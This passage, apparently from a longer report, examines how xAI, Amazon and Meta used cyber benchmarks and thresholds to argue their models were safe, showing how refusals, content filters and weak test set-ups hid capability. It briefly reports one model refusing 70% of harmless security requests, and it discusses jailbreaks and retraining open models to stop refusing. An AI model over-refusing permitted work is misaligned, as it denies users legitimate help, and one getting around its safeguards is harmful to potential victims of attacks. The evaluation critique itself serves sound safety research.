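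The claim about who benefits most is much harder to support. SpaceXAI describes CyberGym as a measure of "offensive cybersecurity capability". A defender who can reproduce a crash can confirm the flaw and fix it, but an attacker can use the same working exploit against anyone who has not installed the fix. Who gains more depends on how quickly organizations update their software, and neither card has evidence on that. SpaceXAI also did not report a test of a complete attack, such as one on a simulated network, so readers have no result showing that the model is poor at such attacks.

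xAI had been less reassuring in its June 2026 framework, published two weeks before the first Grok 4.5 card. It wrote that frontier models running as agents could already give "meaningful uplift" in finding targets, developing exploits and running offensive campaigns, and it expected this to lower the barriers for less skilled attackers. A model could help attackers in these ways and still help defenders more, but the case for releasing it would then depend on weighing the two effects, or on safeguards that keep attackers from getting the help.

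SpaceXAI does have evidence about safeguards. On HackerBench, its internal set of security tasks and requests, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful and dual-use requests and refused none of the benign ones. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 complied with 22.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 25.0% and its GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. SpaceXAI decided which requests a model should refuse, so a rival that deliberately allows more security research would look worse. Results on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) were mixed, with compliance falling from 0.73% to 0.04% on the company's standard set but rising from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public test. The company has continued to emphasize refusals. It claimed a record on HackerBench when it launched Grok 4.7 in September 2026, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

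### How Opus 4.8 went from 0.0% to 78.1%

The CyberGym results also include an unusually clear example of a low score that was not caused by low ability. SpaceXAI published three sets of figures in about five weeks.

| CyberGym score (%) | Grok 4.5 card, July 14 | Grok 4.5 card, July 20 | Grok 4.6 card, August 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 81.8 |
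| GPT-5.6 Sol | not listed | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 79.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | not listed | not listed | 79.7 |

In the first version, SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.5 without safeguards to Opus 4.8 with safeguards, and reported a score of zero for Opus 4.8. A footnote explained that Anthropic's models had refused to reproduce any vulnerabilities. Six days later, SpaceXAI replaced the zero with the result Anthropic had obtained without safeguards. Refusals account for nearly all of the difference between the two Opus 4.8 scores.

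A reader who missed the footnote could have concluded that Opus 4.8 was unable to exploit anything. The score of zero is some evidence of what an ordinary user would have got from the model in that test. But it gives no support to an inability argument, because someone who got past the refusals would have had a model about as capable as Grok 4.5.

The correction also changed the ranking. Grok 4.5 led the three models in the first chart but came third of six in the second, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. By August, GPT-5.5 had moved from below Grok 4.5 to above it, with a score eight points higher than before. SpaceXAI did not explain the change. The revised Grok 4.6 card includes a list of corrections, but the revised July card does not.

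SpaceXAI also gave conflicting accounts of whether it ran the written tests with safeguards. In the July 14 card, it wrote that it had scored Grok 4.5 on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions "under release-tracked safeguards". In the July 20 version, it wrote that the tests in that section were run without safeguards unless otherwise stated. The scores, 90.9% and 87.3%, are the same in both versions, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. Refusals cannot have lowered scores this high by much, but if a model scored 60%, the same uncertainty would make the result nearly useless.

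### The thresholds xAI has published

A capability threshold could set in advance the point at which a model needs more protection, which the changing comparisons cannot do. The company has published four versions of its framework since February 2025, but only the first included numbers for cyberattacks.

| Version | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench | Other numerical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 draft | "X% (e.g. 50%)" | "X% (e.g. 30%)" | Example values for biology tests and for loss of control |
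| August 2025 | None | None | Answers under 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; dishonest under half the time on MASK |
| December 2025 | None | None | Same as August 2025 |
| June 2026 | None | None | None |

In the *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, xAI wrote that it would consider its safeguards adequate only if Grok's scores on the relevant tests were "within stated thresholds". The thresholds were placeholders, and xAI said it would set the actual values later. It listed reference scores beside them of 55.3% for GPT-4 on WMDP-Cyber and 35% for the leading model on Cybench with ten attempts per task.

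Grok 4.6's score of 90.1% does not establish that the model broke the draft's 50% rule. Both example values in the draft were below what existing models could already do, so xAI may have meant them as limits on what a model would answer with its safeguards on. It measured the 90.1% with them off. The draft is unclear about whether the limits apply with safeguards on or off. A usable threshold would have to specify this, because the same model can score above or below it depending on whether it refuses to answer.

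In the draft, xAI also wrote that releasing a model with a high risk of some cyber misuse could be worthwhile overall if the model helped defenders more than attackers. xAI presented this as an exception for a model whose expected benefits outweighed its risk on a particular benchmark. The 2026 cards also include the claim about defenders, but with no published cyber limit to which it could be an exception.

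From August 2025, xAI still listed WMDP and Cybench among its benchmarks but set no limits for them. In both August and December it said it planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks. It did set a limit for honesty, under which a model was supposed to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK. Grok Code Fast 1, whose card xAI dated six days after the August framework, was dishonest 71.9% of the time. Grok 4.1 came in just under the limit, at 49% with reasoning and 46% without. Readers can compare these scores with the limit because xAI published both, but they can't do the same for hacking, where there is no published limit.

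The June 2026 framework is more detailed about process. In it, xAI treats offensive cybersecurity as one of four main areas of risk and promises "strict benchmarking" of models as agents. xAI says it reviews "risk tiers" for each area, adds safety margins and considers other evidence, such as expert testing, when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. But it doesn't describe the tiers, name a benchmark or give a number. The two limits from 2025 are gone, and there is no published threshold for cybersecurity knowledge.

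*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that developers can find it difficult to set and evaluate thresholds for advanced cyber risks. A developer might reasonably decide that no single score on a written test should determine a release. It could still describe in words the level of ability that would change its decision, as Amazon did.

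### Grok 4.6 and the claim to be below the thresholds

In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI nevertheless wrote that the model "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge". The card refers readers to the June 2026 version of the FAIF, the company's framework, for the thresholds, but that document does not contain them.

It is also unclear whether the claim covers cybersecurity. SpaceXAI made it in the introduction to a section on biology and chemistry, which suggests that it does not. But that section also includes the 90.1% score on WMDP-Cyber, in a table headed "WMDP dual-use knowledge", and the cybersecurity section omits it. SpaceXAI makes no other comment that could be about the score.

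If the claim covers WMDP-Cyber and that test has its own threshold, the threshold must be above 90.1%. A threshold for the biology questions would have to be above 90.9%, because SpaceXAI had called Grok 4.5's knowledge "sub-threshold" at that score. Since some questions in the set are faulty, a threshold that high might be close to the best score any model could get. The thresholds may instead combine several tests, or the company may have made an overall judgment, as its framework allows. In either case, the phrase "scores below" suggests a numerical comparison that nobody outside the company can repeat.

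SpaceXAI inferred from the result that the model offers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". The tests in that section did not measure uplift, because they did not compare people working with and without the model. The inference also leaves out untrained people, who are the main concern in Amazon's cyber threshold and would probably gain more from a model that can answer most of the questions. The only increase in dual-use capability since Grok 4.5 that SpaceXAI mentioned in that section was a limited one in biology, for which its example was a 1.9-point rise on the Virology Capabilities Test. The score on WMDP-Cyber rose more, by 6.9 points.

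## Amazon Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite: more knowledge, few hacking tasks solved

Amazon's reassurance differs from xAI's. In papers on Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon's researchers acknowledged that the models scored well on security knowledge, but judged both safe to release partly because the models solved few hacking puzzles. This argument depends on the models being able to know how an attack works without being able to carry it out.

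A model that knows about an attack might still fail to complete it, either because it can't turn its knowledge into a working exploit or because its safeguards stop it. Only the first reason supports an argument that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm. Amazon's tests of Nova Premier did not separate the two.

### Amazon's threshold

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published at the Paris AI summit in early 2025, defines the company's threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches the threshold if it would help "a moderately skilled actor" materially more than public research and other tools do, enough to find new and valuable vulnerabilities and automate exploiting them. Amazon's example of a moderately skilled actor is someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations.

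The shorter definition, about enabling a "non-expert", comes from Krishna and colleagues' paper on Nova 2.0 Lite. It is harder to meet than the framework's definition in one respect, because bringing a non-expert to this level takes a stronger model than bringing someone with a degree-level grounding there. But it omits the requirements that the vulnerabilities be new and that the model help automate the exploitation. The paper's version is probably just a loose paraphrase, since the Frontier Model Forum listed the framework's wording as current in January 2026, the month the paper came out.

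Solving a capture-the-flag puzzle is much easier than finding a new vulnerability in important software, so a very low score on these puzzles could be good evidence that a model is below Amazon's threshold, provided the score reflects what the model can do.

Amazon's framework promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer limits of a model's abilities, followed by a "safeguards evaluation" to check whether the protections are adequate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which Amazon cites, describes the first kind of test as taking place before the developer adds safeguards. Testers may use fine-tuning, prompt engineering and extra software to get the most out of the model. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) repeats that the company compares Nova models with its thresholds "using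 maximal capability assessments".

The order matters because safeguards that lower the score in the first test could make a model look as though it doesn't need them.

### Nova Premier's results

Amazon (2025) published the model card for Nova Premier, then its most capable model, on April 30, 2025. The card lists four tests of cyber capability: SECURE, CTIBench and CyberMetric for knowledge, and Cybench for hands-on tasks. It gives no scores for them, although it gives 95% confidence intervals for several general benchmarks. Amazon concluded that the model "remains below the critical threshold for offensive cyber operations".

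Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) gave more detail in July in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, which compared the model with its predecessor, Nova Pro. They tested knowledge with an "aggregated collection" of public question sets, but did not name the sets or explain how they combined them. They tested practical skill with 40 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench. Nova Premier did clearly better than Nova Pro on the questions but no better on the challenges. The researchers inferred that the added knowledge "did not translate into a higher capacity to execute real-world attacks".

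The Nova Premier paper gives the puzzle results in a chart, without figures in the text. A chart in the later Nova 2.0 Lite paper puts both older models at 2.5%, or one puzzle out of 40. So few solved puzzles can hardly show that the models are equally able. If Nova Premier really had a 5% chance of solving each puzzle, twice that rate, it would still have solved one or none about 40% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ + 40 × 0.05 × 0.95³⁹). It would be safer to conclude that the test detected no improvement than that there was none.

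It is also unclear how hard the researchers tried. They scored the share of tasks solved "in a single response", but their published examples show the model running several commands in turn, so they probably meant a single attempt. They did not say how many steps an attempt could include. In the original *Cybench* experiments, an unguided attempt could run to 15 steps. Extra attempts are an easy way to find out whether a low score is partly bad luck. In the *Cybench* experiments, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks with one attempt and 17.5% on the best of three, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 17.5%.

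Independent research supports the general idea that models know more than they can use. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) introduces CTFKnow, a benchmark of 3,992 questions, half single-choice and half open-ended, on the techniques behind such puzzles. Models did well when the right answer was among the options, but poorly when they had to match a technique to a particular puzzle. Part of the gap therefore appears before any hacking begins, and safeguards are not needed to explain that part.

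### What stopped Nova Premier

Krishna and colleagues also described six of Nova Premier's attempts. Developers seldom publish this much detail about individual attempts. Without these descriptions, readers would not know that safeguards had affected the results.

In the easiest example, the flag was inside a compressed program. Nova Premier recognized the compression tool, unpacked the program, ran it and recovered the flag. This was the only one of the six puzzles it solved.

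Another puzzle involved Python's way of turning stored data back into objects, which can let an attacker run code. Nova Premier identified the weakness and outlined a way to exploit it but, the researchers wrote, "was blocked by content filters before producing the final exploit payload". They counted the puzzle as a failure, but nobody knows whether the payload would have worked.

A third puzzle required the model to reconstruct a secret from unreliable checksums. Nova Premier chose a suitable mathematical method and planned the attack, but its attempt ended before it recovered the flag. No filter blocked it this time. The researchers thought the model had probably stopped short because of its safety training, and they gave a similar explanation for the cryptography puzzles in general, writing that the missing steps were "likely reflecting alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical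 knowledge".

If that explanation is right, the puzzle scores understate what Nova Premier can do. Stricter safeguards on Nova Premier could also hide an improvement over Nova Pro.

The explanation may also be wrong. Weak models often produce a sensible plan and then fail to carry it out, and the researchers reported no test that would distinguish this from reluctance. All eight models in the 2024 *Cybench* experiments scored at least 5%, compared with Nova Premier's 2.5%. That score looks suspiciously low for a model that repaired 42.4% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, not far below the 49% that Amazon listed for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But in its December 2025 card for the Nova 2 family, Amazon gave Nova Premier only 11.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of general command-line work, so the model may have been bad at the kind of work that Cybench requires.

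Amazon could have settled the matter by rerunning the 40 puzzles with the filters off, on a version of the model without refusal training. Rewording the prompt can also reduce refusals, though it would not remove a separate content filter. *Cybench* reports that models refused in early trials, but that only two of the eight still refused on ethical grounds after being told they were cybersecurity experts doing a challenge.

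### What the results show about the product

Despite the filters, the results can support a narrower claim, that customers would get little hacking help from Nova Premier as Amazon sells it. Customers use the model through Bedrock, Amazon's managed service, which filters both prompts and answers. If the testers faced the same filters, their results reasonably measure what a customer would get from one straightforward attempt.

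A determined attacker would make more than one attempt, and the paper's biology results suggest that repeated attempts might succeed. Outside experts asked Nova Premier 120 sensitive questions, and it directly answered 44 that they had marked as questions it should definitely refuse. Amazon put the resulting miss rate at 61%. The filters for cyberattacks may be better, but Krishna and colleagues gave no comparable figure for them.

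Amazon's security staff tried to misuse the model by guiding it through writing malware that could evade detection, and by asking it to find flaws in old versions of open-source projects, from before the developers had fixed them. The second exercise is closer to Amazon's threshold than any puzzle, but the staff did not report how many flaws the model found or missed. They again drew a conclusion about safeguards, that the model "demonstrates capable guardrails", because it deflected requests or triggered filters when the discussion turned to advanced techniques.

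METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised the same problem in another part of the paper. While reviewing whether Nova Premier could automate AI research, it noticed that filters had been active during some simulated scenarios. It recommended repeating certain tests with the safeguards disabled, in case they had hidden some of the model's ability. METR did not review the cyber tests, and Amazon named no other outside reviewer for them. METR's advice applies at least as well to those tests, because the researchers had seen a filter stop an attempt.

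### Nova 2.0 Lite's results

Amazon's January 2026 paper on Nova 2.0 Lite is more informative because Krishna and colleagues named their knowledge tests. They reported that the model scored above 85% on CyberMetric and on SECURE-CWET, the part of SECURE about software weaknesses, and called this "high theoretical proficiency". People with security experience averaged about 72% on the shortest version of CyberMetric, though Amazon did not state which version it used. Amazon did not claim that the model was safe because it lacked security knowledge, and these scores would not have supported that claim.

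The researchers also published Cybench scores for two modes. In unguided mode, the model receives only the puzzle. In guided mode, it answers a series of questions that lead it toward the flag and gets credit only if it answers the last one, which asks for the flag.

| Model | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 2.5% (1 of 40) | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
| Nova Premier | 2.5% (1 of 40) | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
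| Nova 2.0 Lite | 10.0% (4 of 40) | 15.0% (6 of 40) |

The "7.5% uplift" that Amazon described was a rise of 7.5 percentage points in each mode, or three more puzzles. In relative terms, the model solved four times as many puzzles as its predecessors without guidance and twice as many with it. "Uplift" is also confusing because Amazon's threshold uses the word for the help a model gives people, which Cybench does not measure.

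The rise amounts to three puzzles, so "fourfold" makes it sound more alarming than it is. Even in the case most favorable to a real improvement, the calculation used for Grok 4 Fast gives a 25% chance that two equally able models would differ this much (2 × 0.5³). The rise could be luck, or it could partly reflect different safeguards. It came mostly from puzzles rated "easy" or "very easy". Readers should still see the numbers of puzzles, because "7.5%" could suggest that the model was only slightly better than its predecessors.

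### Mistakes described as restraint

The published attempts give better evidence of inability than Nova Premier's did. In one puzzle, the model had to work out how a compression program stored its data, and it answered that a list used 4 bytes when the correct answer was 8. In another, it repeatedly got the name of an important piece of code wrong. These ordinary mistakes suggest that the model had reached the limit of its ability on those puzzles.

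Krishna and colleagues often described such failures as if they were good behavior. They wrote that the 4-byte mistake "avoided completing the final flag extraction step", and that the model had analyzed another puzzle "while maintaining operational boundaries". They concluded that its abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education". A model that fails to write an exploit because it makes mistakes has no such alignment, and its successor may not make the same mistakes.

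The researchers did not state whether the safeguards were on, though they described no attempt that a filter had blocked. It is also unclear how much they did to get the model's best performance. Amazon did more for the coding test on its product card, where Nova 2 Lite scored 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the standard set-up and 64.5% with Amazon's own agent software and more computation per task. The safety paper has no equivalent result for Cybench, although the model's reasoning setting made little difference to its score there.

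### The Hack The Box tests

Amazon also tested Nova 2.0 Lite on Hack The Box, a security training platform with practice machines and networks. The tests were closer to a real attack than Cybench because the environments included corporate networks in which an attacker has to move between machines. Some challenges were private, so the model could not have seen their solutions in training.

The testers gave the model an agent with standard hacking tools and tested it in three phases. The model first worked alone. Where it failed, the testers gave it more context about the scenario. Finally, a person worked with it interactively. The last phase is especially relevant because Amazon's threshold is about people who use a model, and most automated tests don't involve a person.

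Krishna and colleagues reported that the model "did not cross the critical threshold". They observed a "marginal improvement (within 10% of human baseline)" in cloud security testing, based on task difficulty, attack efficiency and time saved. The phrase could mean that people improved by less than 10% with the model's help, or that the model came within 10% of human performance, which would be much more worrying. Their conclusion that the model gave no material uplift suggests they meant the first.

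Amazon did not report how many people took part in the cyber uplift study, how skilled they were, or how many machines the model compromised, although its framework describes uplift studies as controlled trials. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company commissioned an outside study with nearly 800 participants, which found meaningful uplift in planning attacks with radiological materials. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. The paper does not indicate that there was a cyber study on that scale.

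The conclusion that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the threshold is still probably right. Its failures included plain mistakes, it did poorly on harder puzzles even with guidance, and human testers agreed. Better public models also existed. Grok 4.1 had solved 39% of Cybench a month or two earlier, though in a different set-up. Amazon counts only uplift beyond "publicly available research or tools", and if those tools include rival models, Nova 2.0 Lite added little.

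Such a low score can go out of date quickly. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in June that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench task. The gap between knowledge and practice that Amazon relied on had closed, at least on this benchmark, within months of the Nova 2.0 Lite paper.

### What Amazon left out

Both Amazon papers include WMDP scores for biology and chemistry, but neither includes a score for WMDP-Cyber, the third part of the benchmark. Nova 2.0 Lite scored about 82% on the biology questions and 71% on the chemistry questions. Amazon gave no reason for leaving out WMDP-Cyber, whose questions follow the stages of a cyberattack more closely than CyberMetric's do. A WMDP-Cyber score would have let readers compare Nova's security knowledge with that of the Grok models.

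The January paper covers only one of the models that Amazon tested. In the Nova 2 card, Amazon wrote that it had also run the cyber tests on Nova 2 Omni and Nova 2 Pro and that the family was below the threshold, but it published no cyber scores. Nova 2 Pro does better than Nova 2 Lite on related work, scoring 41.3% on Terminal-Bench compared with 32.5%. Krishna and colleagues promised safety reports on other Nova models as they became generally available. As of early December 2026, Amazon does not appear to have published one for Nova 2 Pro.

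## Meta's Llama models: CyberSecEval scores and Google's retest

Meta writes its own security tests, called CyberSecEval, and has used them to reassure people about its Llama models. Some of the tests measure how often a model helps with an attack, some check the code it writes for flaws, and others ask it to break small programs; few are quizzes. In Llama 3's model card, Meta relied on the results for attack requests and flawed code. A model can do well on both and still be good at hacking. This matters more for Llama than for Grok or Nova, because anyone can download Llama and train it to stop refusing.

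### What each version measures

*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests of whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added exploitation exercises and several tests of how a model responds to hostile prompts. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) added simulated phishing, an autonomous attack and a study with human hackers. Meta released a fourth version in 2025, with tests of defensive work such as repairing vulnerable programs. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of the first three versions, each one added categories without replacing the old ones. Readers can therefore learn very little from a "CyberSecEval score" unless the developer names the test.

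| Test | Version | What the score counts | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 1 | Share of code samples with a known weakness | Safer code, or code too poor to be useful |
| Help with cyberattacks | 1 | Share of attack requests that get a useful answer | Less willing or less able to help |
| Prompt injection | 2 | Share of attempts that make the model break its instructions | Harder to hijack |
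| Code interpreter abuse | 2 | Share of requests to misuse an attached code runner that the model accepts | Less willing to help |
| False refusals | 2 | Share of harmless security requests that the model refuses | More useful for legitimate work |
| Exploitation | 2 | Credit for exploiting flaws in small programs | Less able to attack |
| Phishing | 3 | Persuasiveness in a simulated conversation | Less able to deceive |
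| Autonomous attack | 3 | Progress through a simulated ransomware attack | Less able to attack |

A low score is good news in every row, at least for safety, but the reasons differ. A low score for attack requests mostly reflects willingness, which further training can change. A low exploitation score reflects ability, provided the test gave the model a fair chance. (In the first paper, Bhatt and colleagues report insecure code as a pass rate, so there a high number is good.)

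The insecure-code test has the least to do with attackers. Bhatt and colleagues searched open-source software for 50 kinds of weakness. They gave each model either the ten lines before a weakness or a written request for similar code, then checked automatically whether the model reproduced the weakness. The seven models suggested vulnerable code about 30% of the time. Models that were better at coding did so more often, perhaps because they were also better at picking up insecure patterns from training data. The researchers measured code quality separately, since a model that writes unusable code can look secure. A good score can help a company choose a coding assistant, but it is not evidence that the model would be bad at attacking software.

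For the test of attack requests, Meta's security staff wrote fragments of prompts, combined them, and had a language model vary the results. This produced 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods. The model under test answered each request three times. Software checked each answer for a refusal, and if it found none, two other models judged whether the answer would help an attacker. The researchers checked 465 answers by hand and found that this procedure missed 16% of those that would help an attacker.

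On average, models gave useful help with 52% of the requests. The Code Llama models, which Meta had specialized for programming, complied more often than the general Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that this was because Code Llama was better at giving useful answers and may have had less safety training. A compliance rate can't separate these explanations, because a response counts only if the model doesn't refuse and the answer is useful.

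By the spring of 2024, average compliance had fallen to 28%. Bhatt and colleagues credited safety training, since models seldom refuse technical requests outright without it. They had also tested a different set of models, so the fall doesn't show how much any one model changed. At least one model was too cautious. The largest Code Llama model refused 70% of the harmless security requests, while several others refused fewer than 15%.

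### What the Llama 3 card claimed

Meta released Llama 3 on April 18, 2024, the same date as the CyberSecEval 2 paper. In the model card, Meta reported that Llama 3 behaved about as safely as models of similar coding skill, or more safely, on the tests of insecure code and help with attacks. xAI also compared models in its argument for Grok Code Fast 1, but it compared its models' capabilities rather than how they responded to requests.

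It holds up fairly well as a claim about behavior. Comparing models of similar coding skill is sensible, because models that code better tend to do worse on both tests. The CyberSecEval 2 results also support the part about attack requests, on which the Llama 3 family did best of the models tested.

The Llama 3 family refused attack requests most reliably, but Llama 3 70B was also among the best performers in the same paper's exploitation exercises, along with GPT-4 and the largest Code Llama model. The compliance results showed only that Llama 3 usually declined when asked directly, so a reader who saw nothing else could have wrongly concluded that it had little to offer an attacker.

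### Low compliance in a model that anyone can retrain

A compliance rate is the share of requests that a model attempts, multiplied by the share of those attempts that are useful. Suppose one model attempts every request but gives useful help with only 28% of them, while another refuses 72% and gives useful help with the rest. Both score 28%. If someone trains away the refusals, the first model stays at 28%, but the second could rise to nearly 100% if it is as good at the tasks it used to refuse.

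An attacker can work on a private copy of Llama, which Meta has no way to monitor, whereas an attacker using a hosted model has to get past its refusals while the company can watch for attempts. The Llama 3 license lets users modify the model and build new ones from it. Meta's terms forbid using it to create malware, but a criminal can ignore them.

Meta also released Llama Guard, a separate model that filters requests and answers. When Wan and colleagues used it to filter both for Llama 3 405B, harmful answers to attack requests fell by about half, but false refusals rose from almost nothing to 10%. The filter helps a company that hosts Llama for customers, but an attacker running a private copy would leave the filter off.

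Wan and colleagues seem to have understood the difference, since they classed agreement to help with cyberattacks as a risk to application developers and put phishing, hacking and exploitation under risks to third parties. They also recommended the filter to cloud companies that host the model. On this reading, a hosting company can use a compliance rate to estimate how often its service would help a misuser who asks plainly. The test included no jailbreaks or long conversations, so the company should expect a persistent misuser to get more help.

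The model's ability to carry out an attack when it attempts one is better evidence of the risk to victims. The exploitation exercises are meant to measure that ability, but Google's researchers soon found a problem with them.

### The exploitation exercises

In each CyberSecEval 2 exercise, the model reads a program of about 100 lines and must supply an input that exploits its security flaw. Software generates most of the programs at random, so a model can't have memorized the answers. Bhatt and colleagues contrasted this approach with WMDP-Cyber and CyberMetric, which in their view test how well a model retrieves information.

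In the buffer overflow exercises, a program copies its input into a space that is too small, and the excess overwrites neighboring memory. A model gets half credit for changing a particular number stored there, and full credit for changing it to a value the program accepts. In the advanced memory corruption exercises, the model must make a more complicated program crash.

The models did badly, and most scored zero on buffer overflows and on attacks against databases. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". They expected scores to improve as models became better at coding, but treated the low scores as a fair measure of what models could do in April 2024.

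### Project Naptime

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) challenged that assumption. They worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws, and had been building Naptime, a system that lets a language model look for such flaws. They praised Meta's exercises for having clear outcomes, since a program either crashes or doesn't, but thought the conditions were "unrealistically difficult".

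In Meta's version, the model received the whole program and had to reply with a single answer in a fixed format. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a mistake. Few human experts could work like that, because they form an idea, test it and try again.

Glazunov and Brand used the same exercises under different conditions. They let the model reason at length and gave it tools for reading code, doing calculations, observing the program as it ran, and submitting an answer for automatic checking. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. Because a model that begins with a wrong idea tends to stick with it, they also let the model start over up to 20 times and scored each exercise by its best result.

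Google reported new top scores of 1.00 on buffer overflow, up from 0.05, and 0.76 on advanced memory corruption, up from 0.24. The 0.76 came from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. The table shows that model's scores under the different conditions. The last column gives results after Google removed an unintended shortcut from some of the exercises.

| GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption | Advanced, shortcut removed |
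|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | none |
| Google's repeat of Meta's test, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same, with better crash detection | not applicable | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, best of 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 (better detection) | 0.32 (better detection) |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, best of 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflow, most of the improvement came from the tools and room to work that Naptime provided, rather than from repeated attempts. A single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71, while 20 attempts with Meta's prompt scored only 0.20. Even the 0.20 overstates performance, because every success with Meta's prompt earned only half credit. In Google's runs, GPT-4 Turbo never fully solved a buffer overflow exercise under the original conditions, but it solved all of them with Naptime.

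The result for advanced memory corruption is less dramatic. Google used a more sensitive crash detector, which alone doubled the single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32. Adding Naptime's tools raised it only to 0.36. The larger gain came from combining the tools with repeated attempts. With 20 attempts, the score was 0.42 without the tools and 0.76 with them.

The shortcut also inflated that figure. Some of the generated programs crashed when given any character of the wrong type, which made them much easier than Meta had intended. Without the shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score falls to 0.55, and Google's own Gemini 1.5 Pro has the top score, 0.58. Glazunov and Brand published both sets of results, and the corrected set is the better estimate. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected score is still more than four times its score from one attempt under Meta's conditions.

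Naptime barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, which scored 0.21 on buffer overflow with Naptime and 20 attempts, compared with 0.19 without Naptime. Using the tools takes some skill, and smaller models often couldn't complete a whole sequence of steps. The prompt's wording also affected scores. Meta's prompt did not mention that the exercise involved a security flaw. When Google added a sentence to say so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

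This unevenness makes it hard to correct a low score after the fact, because a reader can't adjust every score by the same factor. In Meta's paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 and 0.05, seemingly no different. With proper tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about a fifth of the test and GPT-4 Turbo solved all of it. Both weak and strong models can therefore score near zero in a poor set-up.

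### How far the retest goes

Glazunov and Brand tested only GPT and Gemini models, not Llama, because they needed models that could use tools reliably and had trouble getting the Mistral models to work. Their results therefore show that Meta's exercises could badly understate a model's ability, but they don't establish how much the exercises understated Llama 3's.

Counting the best of 20 attempts is reasonable for these exercises because an attacker with a copy of a program can also try many inputs in private and keep the one that works. It would be too generous for attacks on a live company network, where failed attempts may raise an alarm. Some of the advanced exercises were probably beyond GPT-4 Turbo even with repeated attempts. It scored 0.76 on them, but if it had had a 36% chance on every exercise in every attempt, 20 attempts would have solved more than 99.9% of them (1 − 0.64²⁰).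 More steps per attempt might still have helped, since Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.60 to 0.76 on the uncorrected exercises when Google allowed 32 steps instead of 16.

The exercises are also much simpler than real security research. Each program is short, always contains a flaw, and takes its input in an obvious way. In large software projects, much of the work is deciding where to look and what an attacker could control. Glazunov and Brand described the models' work as "rather basic" and thought such tools needed to improve much more before they could affect security researchers' daily work.

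Despite the different scores, Google and Meta both thought that the models of early 2024 were not about to transform hacking. Meta was probably right, but its exercises were poor evidence for that conclusion. The original test might have kept producing low scores even if a later model had become dangerous, and Glazunov and Brand warned that a breakthrough could go unnoticed for this reason.

Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how the project's successor soon found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for its developers to fix it before release. The system was looking for variants of known flaws, which is easier than searching without a starting point, but it succeeded with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from the same generation as those in the retest.

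### Llama 3.1: better tests, but still little elicitation

Wan and colleagues' paper is dated July 23, 2024, about a month after Google's. It covers the model they call Llama 3 405B, which Meta released as part of Llama 3.1. They tested ability much more directly than Meta had for the first Llama 3 models, partly by using people and agents.

For the phishing test, Meta used a "helpful-only" version of Llama, without the safety training, so that refusals would not lower its score. The model had to persuade another language model, playing an employee with an invented biography, to do something unsafe such as opening a malicious attachment. Human graders gave Llama 3 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. Only four people graded the conversations, and a simulated victim may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. A helpful-only model is the right kind for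 an ability test, but Meta did not say that it used one for the exploitation exercises.

In the autonomous test, Llama controlled one computer and tried to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on another. Over 85 runs, it was good at finding services on the target and sometimes identified weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit one failed. Wan and colleagues judged the risk of autonomous attacks to be low because of the model's "very limited assessed capabilities". This is an inability argument, and the failures support it better than a low compliance rate could. A study of 62 Meta employees also supports it, having found no significant benefit from using the model.

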